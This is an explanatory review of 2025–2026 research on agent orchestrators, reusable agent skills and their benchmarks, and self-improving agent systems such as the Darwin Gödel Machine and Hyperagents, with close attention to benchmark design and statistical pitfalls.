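Some controllers do learn across problems. The Japanese company Sakana AI has built three, which it calls coordinators or orchestrators, and they direct models much larger than themselves.

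*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller built on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, a small added layer reads that model's internal state, picks one of seven models to call, and assigns the chosen model to plan, do the work or check the work. The run ends when a model in the checking role accepts the answer, or after five turns.

Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 of the controller's parameters, using an evolutionary method. The method creates about 32 slightly different versions of the controller, scores each on complete tasks, and combines them into the next version, giving more weight to those that scored well. The researchers argue that ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here because each parameter has only a tiny effect on whether the final answer is right, and noise hides that effect.

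On three of four benchmarks, Trinity came close to the score of an oracle choosing among its seven models. The best model routers were 10 to 30 points short of a similar oracle score. But Trinity can make up to five calls per question and use some of them to check answers, while a router makes only one. Xu and colleagues also ran the models with minimal reasoning effort and a limit of 4,096 tokens in this comparison, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

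*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes the whole plan, up to five steps long, before any worker starts. For each step it writes an instruction, names a worker and lists which earlier results that worker may see. For one programming problem about arrays, it had one model devise an algorithm and another turn the algorithm into code. A plan earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if the answer is wrong, and 0 if the program can't read the plan. Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible instructions but didn't include checks. By the end it used planners, checks and rounds of revision, though it had trained on only 960 problems.

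The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, three of which were absent from its training, while GPT-5, its best worker model, averaged 74.8%. Choosing the best single model for each benchmark in hindsight would have given 75.8%, so more than half of the Conductor's gain over GPT-5 can't be explained by picking the right model for each type of question. The basic version plans in advance, so it can't change course when a step goes badly. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can call itself again partway through, read a worker's output and write a new plan.

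Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial versions. The faster one, Fugu, drops Trinity's roles and only chooses which model to call. Sakana first ran every model several times on each training question and trained Fugu to favour the models that scored higher. The company then used an evolutionary method to train Fugu on whole coding sessions, rewarding it only if the task was finished. Some models plan well but are unreliable at using tools and editing files, and these differences appeared in whole sessions but don't show up in single questions.

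The slower version, Fugu-Ultra, builds a workflow of several models for each request. Sakana AI reports that its systems beat all publicly available models on several demanding benchmarks. However, Sakana took the other models' scores from their developers, who may have tested under different conditions.

These systems come closer than the Meta-Reasoning Agent to learning which method fits which problem, but they mostly learn which model to call and what role to give it. The called model still chooses how to approach the problem, unless the Conductor names a method in its instructions.

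### Do simpler systems do as well?

A controller needs to outperform simpler ways of using the same budget, and the simplest is to run the same agent several times and keep the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives an example in which five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A single run scores 5.4 on average, the best of two runs averages 7.1, and the best of all five is 9. These gains require no controller, but the calculation assumes a verifier that always identifies the best result.

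Without a verifier, repeated attempts help much less. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with up to five attempts at each. One attempt solved about 68% of the tasks. Five attempts solved 72.3% when the model chose which one to submit, and 82.0% when the benchmark's own tests chose. If about 82% of tasks had at least one correct attempt, the models chose a correct one in about 88% of those tasks. Without the tests, repeatedly revising one attempt solved 69.3%, and a loop that rewrote the harness did no better than a single attempt.

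Repeated attempts also help newer models less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that use the same total number of tokens and count as a success if any of them is right. The benefit of splitting shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt, even though the scoring assumed a perfect selector for the ten short ones.

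The other simple option, then, is to let one agent work for a long time. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tried this on MLE-bench, where agents build machine-learning systems and the benchmark ranks them against human competitors. They gave one coding agent 24 hours, a few simple tools and a short prompt to continue whenever it stopped. They then added common ways of organising several agents. The table shows how often each version won a medal on 14 tasks with the model GLM 5.2, and how often it would have won if it had always submitted its best work:

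| Version | Medals won | Medals with the best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that can delegate to others | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that can message each other | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of the additions gave a significant improvement. The single agent lost about 5 points by submitting the wrong work, the three separate agents lost about 8, and the three that exchanged messages lost about 20. Running agents in parallel therefore made selection worse. The agent that could delegate lost only about 2 points this way, but even its best work would have won fewer medals than the single agent's best work. Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the single agent with four published systems that manage this kind of work. None beat it with a leading model, but one did slightly better on average with the smaller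 Gemma 4 31B, so outside control may help weaker models more.

These results seem to conflict with the Meta-Reasoning Agent's 12 wins. The difference may be partly due to how long the systems kept working. Brilliantov and colleagues told their agent to continue until time ran out, while Dahal and colleagues let every system stop early. Under direct control, GPT-5.5 stopped after using less than a fifth of its allowance. A prompt to continue might have closed some of the gap, although Opus 4.8 gained little when it worked for longer under direct control.

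The tasks also differ in feedback. An agent on MLE-bench can get a rough score for each attempt by testing it on data it has set aside. A worker writing an olympiad proof gets no score, so the controller's verdicts are the main guide to which proof to submit. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to take tasks with no score, such as the olympiad proofs, give a single agent the same prompt to continue, and compare it with the staged controller at the same number of calls.

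## Are methods written by people better than methods written by models?

Human-written methods clearly beat those that models write before trying a task. When a model can test and revise its methods, they match or beat the human-written ones on the main benchmark, but the model has usually practised on the same tasks that the benchmark scores. On new tasks, methods learned from experience have so far added only a few percentage points. Human-written methods also lose much of their value when an agent has to find the right one in a large collection.

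Dahal and colleagues' controller got its rules about when to use a method from its instructions. A skill stores the same sort of knowledge in a file that any agent can load when needed.

### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder of files, in a format that Anthropic proposed in 2025 and that OpenAI's Codex and other coding agents now also use. Only one file, SKILL.md, is compulsory. It begins with a name and a short description, and the instructions follow. The folder may also hold scripts that the agent can run and documents it can consult. This made-up skill would suit the proof agent with a doubtful lemma:

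```
name: test-doubtful-lemma
description: Search for a counterexample to an unproved claim.
  Use this when a proof depends on a claim about whole numbers
  and you are not sure the claim is true.
```

1. Write the claim as a function that returns true or false.
2. Run scripts/search.py on every case up to 10,000.
3. If a case fails, drop the claim and revise the proof.
4. If no case fails, try to prove the claim. The search is
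   not a proof.
```

At the start of a task, the harness gives the agent only the name and description of each installed skill. If a description seems to fit, the agent opens the file, follows the instructions and runs any scripts they mention. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) divides this process into discovery, interpretation, execution and completion.

Loading skills in stages saves space in the prompt. A typical SKILL.md file is about 1,200 tokens long, so 100 of them would take 120,000 tokens. If each description takes 50 tokens, the agent can choose among all 100 skills after reading only 5,000 tokens.

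The drawback is that the agent has to choose from the description alone. If the example said only "Search for a counterexample", the agent might never open it, or might open it for claims about infinite sets that no search could test. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) formally defines a skill as including its instructions, its supporting files and the conditions for using it. The person who writes a skill therefore supplies both a technique and a rule for when to use it, but the agent still has to recognise when the rule applies.

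### What human-written skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) is the best-known test of skills. Its 84 tasks cover 11 fields and include finding the days on which rivers flooded and comparing the holdings that investment funds report to regulators. A program checks each result. Seven combinations of model and harness attempted every task without skills and with curated skills, which people had written for that kind of task. The task descriptions don't mention any skills, so the agent has to decide whether to use one. Five combinations also attempted the tasks with skills they had written themselves. The experiment produced 7,308 valid runs.

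Across all seven combinations, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. These are the five that tried all three conditions:

| Model and harness | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
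| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Average | 22.3% | 38.8% | 21.0% |

With curated skills, the small Haiku 4.5 did better than the much larger Opus 4.5 did without them. The benefit varied by field, from 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing to only 6.0 in mathematics and 4.5 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to training data, which includes a great deal of code and mathematics but much less about specialised procedures at work.

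A flood-risk task shows how a skill can supply knowledge of which method to use. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution to the river data, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified Log-Pearson Type III, the US Geological Survey's standard distribution, and explained how to call the function that fits it. Agents with the skill passed 68.5% of the time. The distribution was probably in the models' training data, but they didn't apply it to this problem without the skill.

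A later version of the paper, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), repeats the test on newer models, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%. This gain of 16.6 points is close to the 16.2 points reported in February, although the newer models started from a higher score. GPT-5.5 had the highest score without skills, 51.5% in the OpenHands harness, and skills raised it to 67.3%. The gain also depended on the harness, as Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

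### Objections to the benchmark

*SkillsBench Review*, a published critique, argues that the average gain may be an upper limit. Li and colleagues asked for skills that cover a class of problems, but the reviewers found that the person who wrote each task had also supplied its skills. One skill includes a script for comparing investment funds between the second and third quarters of 2025, the same two quarters the task covers. The healthcare result comes from only two tasks. The benchmark also accepts only tasks that a program can check, which excludes most legal, medical and managerial judgments, such as whether a non-compete clause is enforceable.

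The benchmark's maintainers probably inflated the gain too by rejecting tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That is reasonable for comparing skills, but it makes the average a poor guide to what a skill would add to an ordinary task. If skills add 20 points on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, the true average gain is 10, but a benchmark built only from the first half would show an average gain of 20. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) similarly keeps tasks that an agent usually fails without a skill and can solve with a human-written one.

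The benchmark SWE-Skills-Bench used skills that were already public. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes it as pairing 49 software-engineering skills with 565 tasks. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises its result as a limited average improvement, which fits the small gain for software in the February test.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked the source code of SkillsBench and reanalysed 7,554 of its public runs. They found grading problems in three tasks, on which skills appeared to add 74.6 points on average, compared with 18.7 for the whole set. Removing these three of the 87 tasks would lower the average by only about two points if every task counts equally. Four other tasks had placeholders instead of skills, which would make skills look less useful than they are.

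More importantly, Li, Chen and colleagues reported that scores were lower with skills on 16 of the 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points. In the later version, scores were lower on 13 of 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. That largest drop is four more failures in 54 runs (18 combinations with three runs each), which could easily happen by chance on at least one of 87 tasks. Zhang and Long found no statistically significant drop on any task after correcting for the number of tasks. However, Li, Liu and colleagues read through runs that went badly and found skills that prescribed one heavy procedure without specifying when a simpler one would do. This may be a real weakness in some skills, but the scores don't establish how often it matters.

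### Writing a skill before trying the task

In the February test, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points. Li, Chen and colleagues saw two kinds of failure. Some skills were too vague to help, such as one that advised "use pandas for data processing" without saying which functions of that data-analysis library to call. On manufacturing and finance tasks, models often didn't notice that they needed specialised knowledge and used general methods instead. They conclude that models can't reliably write the procedures they benefit from reading.

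That conclusion is broader than the experiment. The models wrote their skills in a single pass before they attempted the task, so they had no results to learn from. A model gains no new information by writing down what it already knows, so one would expect a change near zero. The test is good evidence that a model can't replace an expert by writing itself advice, but it doesn't show much about what a model could write after trying the task and seeing where it failed. O'Reilly's *Agent skills work but the research shows most teams are building them wrong* reports a similar objection from an engineer, who argues that skilled teams don't build skills this way.

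In the later version, self-written skills did even worse. One agent wrote the skills using Anthropic's guide to skill writing and was told not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then had to solve the task with only those skills. On the three combinations tested, self-written skills lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

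Li, Liu and colleagues read some of these runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini's harness, the second agent never opened or mentioned the new skills, so their content can't have affected the result. In Claude Code, both agents shared one run, and on one task the first spent so long writing that the second produced nothing. Both problems come from the design of the test. Some skills were also wrong. One insisted that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and the agent that followed it calculated a mass 1,000 times too small or too large, while the curated skill warned against that very assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.)

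The clearest success came from a skill that was closer to an answer key, since it listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing. Its author had worked in the same environment as the test. A good score on one task therefore doesn't show that a skill would help with another task of the same kind.

### Learning from attempts and feedback

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, let a model revise its skills after seeing them fail. The procedure has four steps:

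1. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts a skill from the task, some background material and a general guide to writing skills, then tries the skill out.
2. A separate session of the same model writes tests for the result. It can see the task and the output, but not the skill or the reasoning behind it.
3. If the output fails those tests, the second session explains what went wrong and the first revises the skill. This can happen up to 15 times.
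4. Once the output passes, the benchmark's own hidden test grades a fresh run and reports only pass or fail. After a fail, the second session writes stricter tests and the cycle repeats, with up to five uses of the hidden test.

The researchers compared the resulting skills with others on 85 SkillsBench tasks, using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| Written by the model in one pass | 32.0% |
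| Drafted, self-tested and revised by the model with Anthropic's guide | 34.1% |
| Written by people | 53.5% |
| *CoEvoSkills* | 71.1% |

In the third row, the model also tested and revised its skills at least three times, but gained almost nothing. Feedback seems to help when it comes from outside the session that wrote the skill, either from the independent tester or from the hidden test. The pass rate also rose with each round of feedback. The first drafts did no better than no skills, but by the third round the revised skills did better than human-written ones.

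Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people. But the model practised on the same tasks that produced its final score, and received up to five pass/fail results from the test that would grade it. If a task doesn't say whether a scan is in millimetres or metres, for example, the model can try millimetres and switch if that fails. People who write skills for SkillsBench follow stricter rules, which forbid values taken from the task and commands that solve it outright. Their skills are therefore meant to be more general than the model-written skills that scored higher.

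Zhang and colleagues also suggest that human procedures don't suit the way models work. Their main example is natural science, where human-written skills lowered the score in their experiment. But in the benchmark's own figures, curated skills added 21.9 points in natural science in the February test, and 28.8 in the later version, more than in any other field.

The evidence that the skills work for other models is stronger. Skills written by Opus 4.6 raised GPT-5.2's score from 29.6% to 65.0%, not far below the 69.8% GPT-5.2 reached with its own skills. They raised DeepSeek V3's score from 13.0% to 48.8%. These tests reused the same tasks, so they show that the skills transfer between models, but not whether they transfer to new problems.

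Later studies on SkillsBench show the same pattern with smaller margins. *SkillAxe* (2026) found that a single round of evaluation and revision closed 47% to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills. In *Skill∞* (2026), which builds up a skill from a generic starting point, the agent passed 60.7% of the time with the learned skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the model wrote without feedback. A well-designed loop can match or slightly beat human-written skills on these tasks.

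### Do learned skills help with new tasks?

Kang and colleagues, at MIT and Microsoft, tested learned skills only on tasks that had not been used to write them. An agent using GPT-5.4 first attempted each task ten times without skills. For each skill, the same model then read up to 50 records of those attempts, from at most ten tasks, and wrote the skill in one go. The researchers split the tasks into five groups and tested the agent on each group using skills written from the other four.

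On ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of customer and staff support requests, the best version raised the pass rate by 3.8 points from 48.9%. On APEX-Agents, where agents write financial analyses and legal memos, it was 1.6 points from 26.6%. Both gains are distinguishable from zero, but they are much smaller than the 40 points that *CoEvoSkills* gained on tasks it had practised. Some of the difference must come from the method, because Kang and colleagues never revised a skill after writing it. They also didn't test human-written skills, so the study can't show whether an expert would have done better on these tasks.

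The study does isolate the effect of knowing which attempts succeeded. The model wrote one set of skills from records of successes and failures with the outcomes marked, and another from the same records with the outcomes hidden. Hiding the outcomes lowered later scores by 3.1 points on the support tasks and 0.3 on the professional ones, and none of the skills written this way gave a gain distinguishable from zero. This is a practical obstacle because a company often can't check whether its agent handled a customer's request correctly.

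The best form for a skill also depended on the type of task. Agents did better on the support tasks with ordered lists of steps. On the professional tasks, they did slightly better with a description of the things involved, their possible states and the rules that govern them, which leaves the order of work to the agent.

Repeated revision might produce larger gains on new tasks, but the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested three programs that repeatedly edit a skill and keep the edits that score better. One of them, SkillOpt, was run with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, on three benchmarks each. On separate test tasks, its final skill beat the starting skill in two of the six cases, did worse in three, and was identical in one. The changes ranged from −11.1 to +5.6 points.

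Such a program can keep useless or harmful edits by chance. Another of the three, SkillAdam, keeps an edit if the edited skill passes more of ten practice tasks than the current one. Suppose an edit makes no difference, and the agent passes each task 60% of the time either way. The edited skill will still pass more tasks about 41% of the time, so the program will keep many useless edits and some harmful ones. Testing on 100 tasks would filter out more of the harmful ones, but would take ten times as many runs.

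Agents could also share learned skills. In *SkillX*, Wang, Yu and colleagues argue that agents which learn separately repeat each other's exploration and gain knowledge that fails to generalise. Their system automatically builds a library of skills in advance for other agents to load.

### Finding the right skill in a large collection

An agent in ordinary use doesn't receive two or three skills chosen for its task. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million public skills, including copies listed on more than one site, and rated their average quality at 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their benchmark.

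Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much of the benefit survives in more realistic conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly difficult arrangements:

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curated skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
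| The curated skills, with a free choice | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| A search of the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| A search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Compared with having no skills, Opus 4.6 gained 20 points when it was forced to load them, 4.7 when it had to search for the same skills, and 3.0 when nobody had written a skill for the task. In that last case, Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills. Liu and colleagues think irrelevant skills misled them, although the differences of 2.0 and 0.8 points amount to only a few runs.

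Opus 4.6 lost part of the benefit by not opening skills it already had. When free to choose, it loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs. When the researchers added unrelated skills to bring the list to five, this fell to 31% and the pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. Agents have similar difficulty with long lists of tools. But loading more skills doesn't always help. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs when free to choose, and ordering it to load them all made no difference to its score.

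Search was another source of loss. A single search using the task's description put 47.0% of the right skills in its top five results. An agent that wrote its own queries, looked at the results and searched again found 65.5%. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with 4,392 test queries, also found that the best ready-made search program had limited success.

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the agent adapt the skills it retrieved. The agent reads the task and the skills, makes a first attempt and judges the result itself, with no access to the benchmark's tests. It then writes a new skill that keeps only the useful parts. In one case, it combined two partly relevant skills on training a neural network across several processors, and with the new skill it passed tests that it had not passed with the originals.

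On SkillsBench, refinement raised Opus 4.6's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills. When it didn't, the score stayed at about 38%. Liu and colleagues conclude that refinement makes better use of relevant material but can't supply what is missing. It can also lower the score if the model misjudges which skills were useful. Kimi's score, for example, fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

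The same method worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose command-line tasks weren't designed with skills in mind. Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in the collection, and 65.5% after refining them. Kimi scored 46.6%, 50.6% and 56.2% in the same three conditions. This is the best evidence that public skills can help with tasks their authors never saw. But refining a skill includes an extra attempt at the task, and extra attempts alone improved scores on the newer version of this benchmark, so some of the 4.1 points that Opus 4.6 gained from refining may come from the extra attempt.

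*SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a test closer to everyday use, in which an agent chooses from whatever skills are installed and may also have memories of earlier work. The paper describes the design and a first set of tasks in materials science and biology, but doesn't report results yet.

### Paying experts to teach models

People also teach models during training. AI companies pay experts for three kinds of material, which differ in how they teach a model when to use a method.

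An expert can write a demonstration, a complete worked solution that the model learns to imitate. If a mathematician pauses during a solution to look for a counterexample to a doubtful lemma, the demonstration includes both the decision and the situation that prompted it. The SMART training set similarly includes written reasons for using or not using a tool.

An expert can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade answers. Unlike an outcome reward, a rubric can reward a good decision directly, for instance with a point for testing a lemma before relying on it.

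The third product is a training environment, which consists of a task, the tools to work on it and a verifier. The expert defines what counts as success, and the model has to discover by trial which methods achieve it. SkillsBench tasks have the same parts. The benchmark's maintainers accepted 87 of 400 submissions from 142 contributors, which suggests that a good task takes a lot of work to make.

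*SkillsBench Review* reports that the makers of the GPQA science questions paid experts with doctorates about $95 an hour, plus bonuses for good questions. At that rate, one demonstration of a four-hour task would cost $380, and 10,000 would cost $3.8 million. The review also cites GDPVal and APEX, whose makers recruited professionals to build tasks in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking. The version of APEX for agents has 480 tasks, each with a private rubric.

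A skill takes far less expert time than demonstrations do, because one person can write it once for every model that can read it. That person can also correct it in minutes, whereas correcting what a model learned from 10,000 demonstrations would mean changing the data and training again.

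## Can a system improve the way it improves itself?

Some systems can rewrite their own improver, the part that proposes changes, and in several 2026 experiments these systems outperformed ones whose improver stayed fixed. In one experiment, the better improver also helped on a new kind of task. However, no experiment has shown the gains speeding up from round to round, and many gains from self-improvement loops shrink or disappear on tasks not used in the loop.

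The improver, usually a language model, proposes a change to an agent's prompts, tools or code, and the loop keeps the change if the agent then scores higher on a set of tasks. The quality of these scores limits how well the loop can work, and they are noisy because the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### Why the best-looking change disappoints

Suppose the improver proposes 100 variants of an agent. Their true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. One round of testing measures each gain with an error that has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 100 such values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking variant appears to be about 5.6 points better than the original agent. But real differences account for only 1/(1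 + 4), or a fifth, of the variance in the measurements, so on average only a fifth of that apparent gain, about 1.1 points, is real.

If the loop had ten times the testing budget, it could test more variants or test each one more often:

| | Apparent gain of the winner | Average true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variants, one round of tests each | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 variants, one round of tests each | 7.2 | 1.4 |
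| 100 variants, ten rounds of tests each | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Testing each variant more carefully produces a larger real gain, even though the measured gain is smaller. In all three cases, retesting the winner after choosing it would give an unbiased estimate of its gain on those tasks. But retesting removes only random error. A variant that wins because it fits some quirk of the practice tasks will keep winning on them, and only different tasks can reveal the problem.

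### Improvers that can edit themselves

If the improver is fixed, a self-improvement loop can get better at its tasks, but it produces every proposal by the same procedure. Adding a second program to improve the improver only moves the fixed part up a level. Agents face the same regress when they decide how to decide. The alternative is to let the improver edit its own code.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can, in theory, improve the way it improves itself. It changes its code only after proving that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* describes it as starting with axioms about its hardware, code and goal, and a proof-search procedure, which it can also rewrite. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than searching longer for another rewrite. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. The success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, needed no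 proofs. Ren and colleagues say it changed itself and later undid changes that hadn't led to lasting acceleration in reward. They add that early systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, whereas language models can now suggest sensible changes directly.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) tests changes to the improver itself. It starts with a simple "seed" improver, a program that uses a language model to find better versions of a piece of code. In each round, the current improver tries to improve its own source code, and STOP scores each new version by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. The designers reasoned that an improver that is good at improving other programs is probably also good at improving itself. The improver could read the scoring function's source code, and it found significant improvements less often when the designers gave it only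 an English description.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites itself and keeps an archive of its past versions. The system starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and a record of the parent's attempt at a coding task, then writes up one proposed improvement in the form of a bug report.
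3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive with its score.

Unlike a plain loop that keeps only the best version, the archive also keeps weaker ones, because a change that lowers the score today may make a later improvement possible. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar archive and gives the exact rule for choosing parents. An agent's weight rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Suppose the three best agents average 30%. An agent that scores 30% and has four children gets 0.5 for its score times 1/5 for its children, a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.27 × 1, or 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to be chosen.

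The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because step 3 is a coding task. A child that is better at fixing other people's programs is probably also better at changing its own. Over 80 rounds, its score on Polyglot, a benchmark of small programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The same reasoning doesn't apply outside coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes poetry. Writing better poems wouldn't make it any better at editing its own code. The system also can't change the instructions for step 2, which people wrote to tell the language model what to look for in the records of coding tasks.

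### Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make everything that steps 2 and 3 do editable. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and an improver that can edit all of the program's code, including its own. The first version is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the response. Its improver has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, and can see the test results so far and the number of rounds left.

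The researchers ran this system on two unrelated tasks at once. In the first, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, an agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot can learn from them. The agent practised writing rewards for walking, but in the final test it had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible.

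They compared the system with several others, each of which ran for 100 rounds. One kept its original improver throughout. Another had no archive, so each child simply replaced its parent. The third was the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and the fourth was a version of it whose instructions in step 2 the researchers had rewritten by hand for these two tasks. The table gives each system's median score on unseen tests over five runs, together with the scores of two existing solutions that people had designed:

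| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every version listed above the hand-customised machine in the table. It also scored higher than the hand-customised machine on both tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant. With five runs per method, the exact form of the paper's significance test can reach the usual threshold only if one method wins all five paired comparisons, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference. Rewarding height directly produces a robot that stands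 as tall as it can, and the hand-customised machine's rewards often did no better, whereas Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump.

On coding, Hyperagents ended slightly below the original machine. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original reached 30.7%. Hyperagents started from a simpler agent, so its gain of 18.3 points was similar to the original's 16.5 despite the lower final score. Both systems used models from 2024 and early 2025 for this test, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current coding agents can do.

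### What the improver learned

The improver added several tools for its own use. One recorded the scores of past versions and calculated whether they were rising. Another was a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one entry, the improver noted that version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many, that version 64 was more balanced but less accurate, and that the next version should combine the two. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the improver recorded that the previous change had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

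It also learned to plan around the budget. One version of the improver adds advice to its own instructions based on the number of rounds left. With more than five left, the advice is to consider fundamental changes, and with two or fewer, to fix serious bugs and make cautious adjustments. Without being told to, the improver created this rule about when to use which method and stored it as code.

However, judgment on paper review improved less than the rise from 0.0 to 0.71 suggests. The first agent scored 0.0 because it returned its answers in the wrong format and the scoring program couldn't read them. In one round, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent that accepted every paper and returned its answers in the right format would score about 0.5. Most of the rise could therefore come from fixing the format. Only the rise from about 0.5 to 0.71 reflects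 better judgment, and the existing reviewer, at 0.63, had already achieved more than half of that gain.

The zeros in the middle of the table have a similar explanation. A median of 0.0 over five runs means at least three runs never fixed the format. The fixed improver had the test results available, but its one-line instruction didn't tell it to use them. The editable improver's changes to itself included summarising earlier results and adding the summary to its instructions. A person could have added that in a few minutes, as the good scores of the hand-customised machine suggest. So Hyperagents did improve its improver, but it started with a very weak one.

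### Testing the improver on a new task

Higher scores don't prove that the improver got better, because the task agent changed as well. To test the improver alone, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues defined imp@50. They freeze an improver, give it a starting task agent, and let it produce 50 new versions. They then choose the best version using separate validation tasks, and imp@50 is that version's test score minus the starting agent's score. An improver that takes an agent from 0.10 to 0.40 has an imp@50 of 0.30.

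They used a task that the system had never practised, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems on a four-level scale and match the grades that experts gave. From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, they took one hyperagent and carried it over to this task. They chose agents whose descendants had improved most in the fewest steps, instead of those with the highest scores. They then repeated the test with only the task agent carried over, with only the improver, and with neither:

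| Carried over from earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The results are also consistent, as the worst run with a carried-over improver (0.54) scored close to the best run without one (0.56). Agents carried over from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine scored an imp@50 of 0.0 on the new task. The habits of keeping records and reading results helped with grading, but the instructions that people had written for the earlier tasks did not. This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn something general about how to improve agents.

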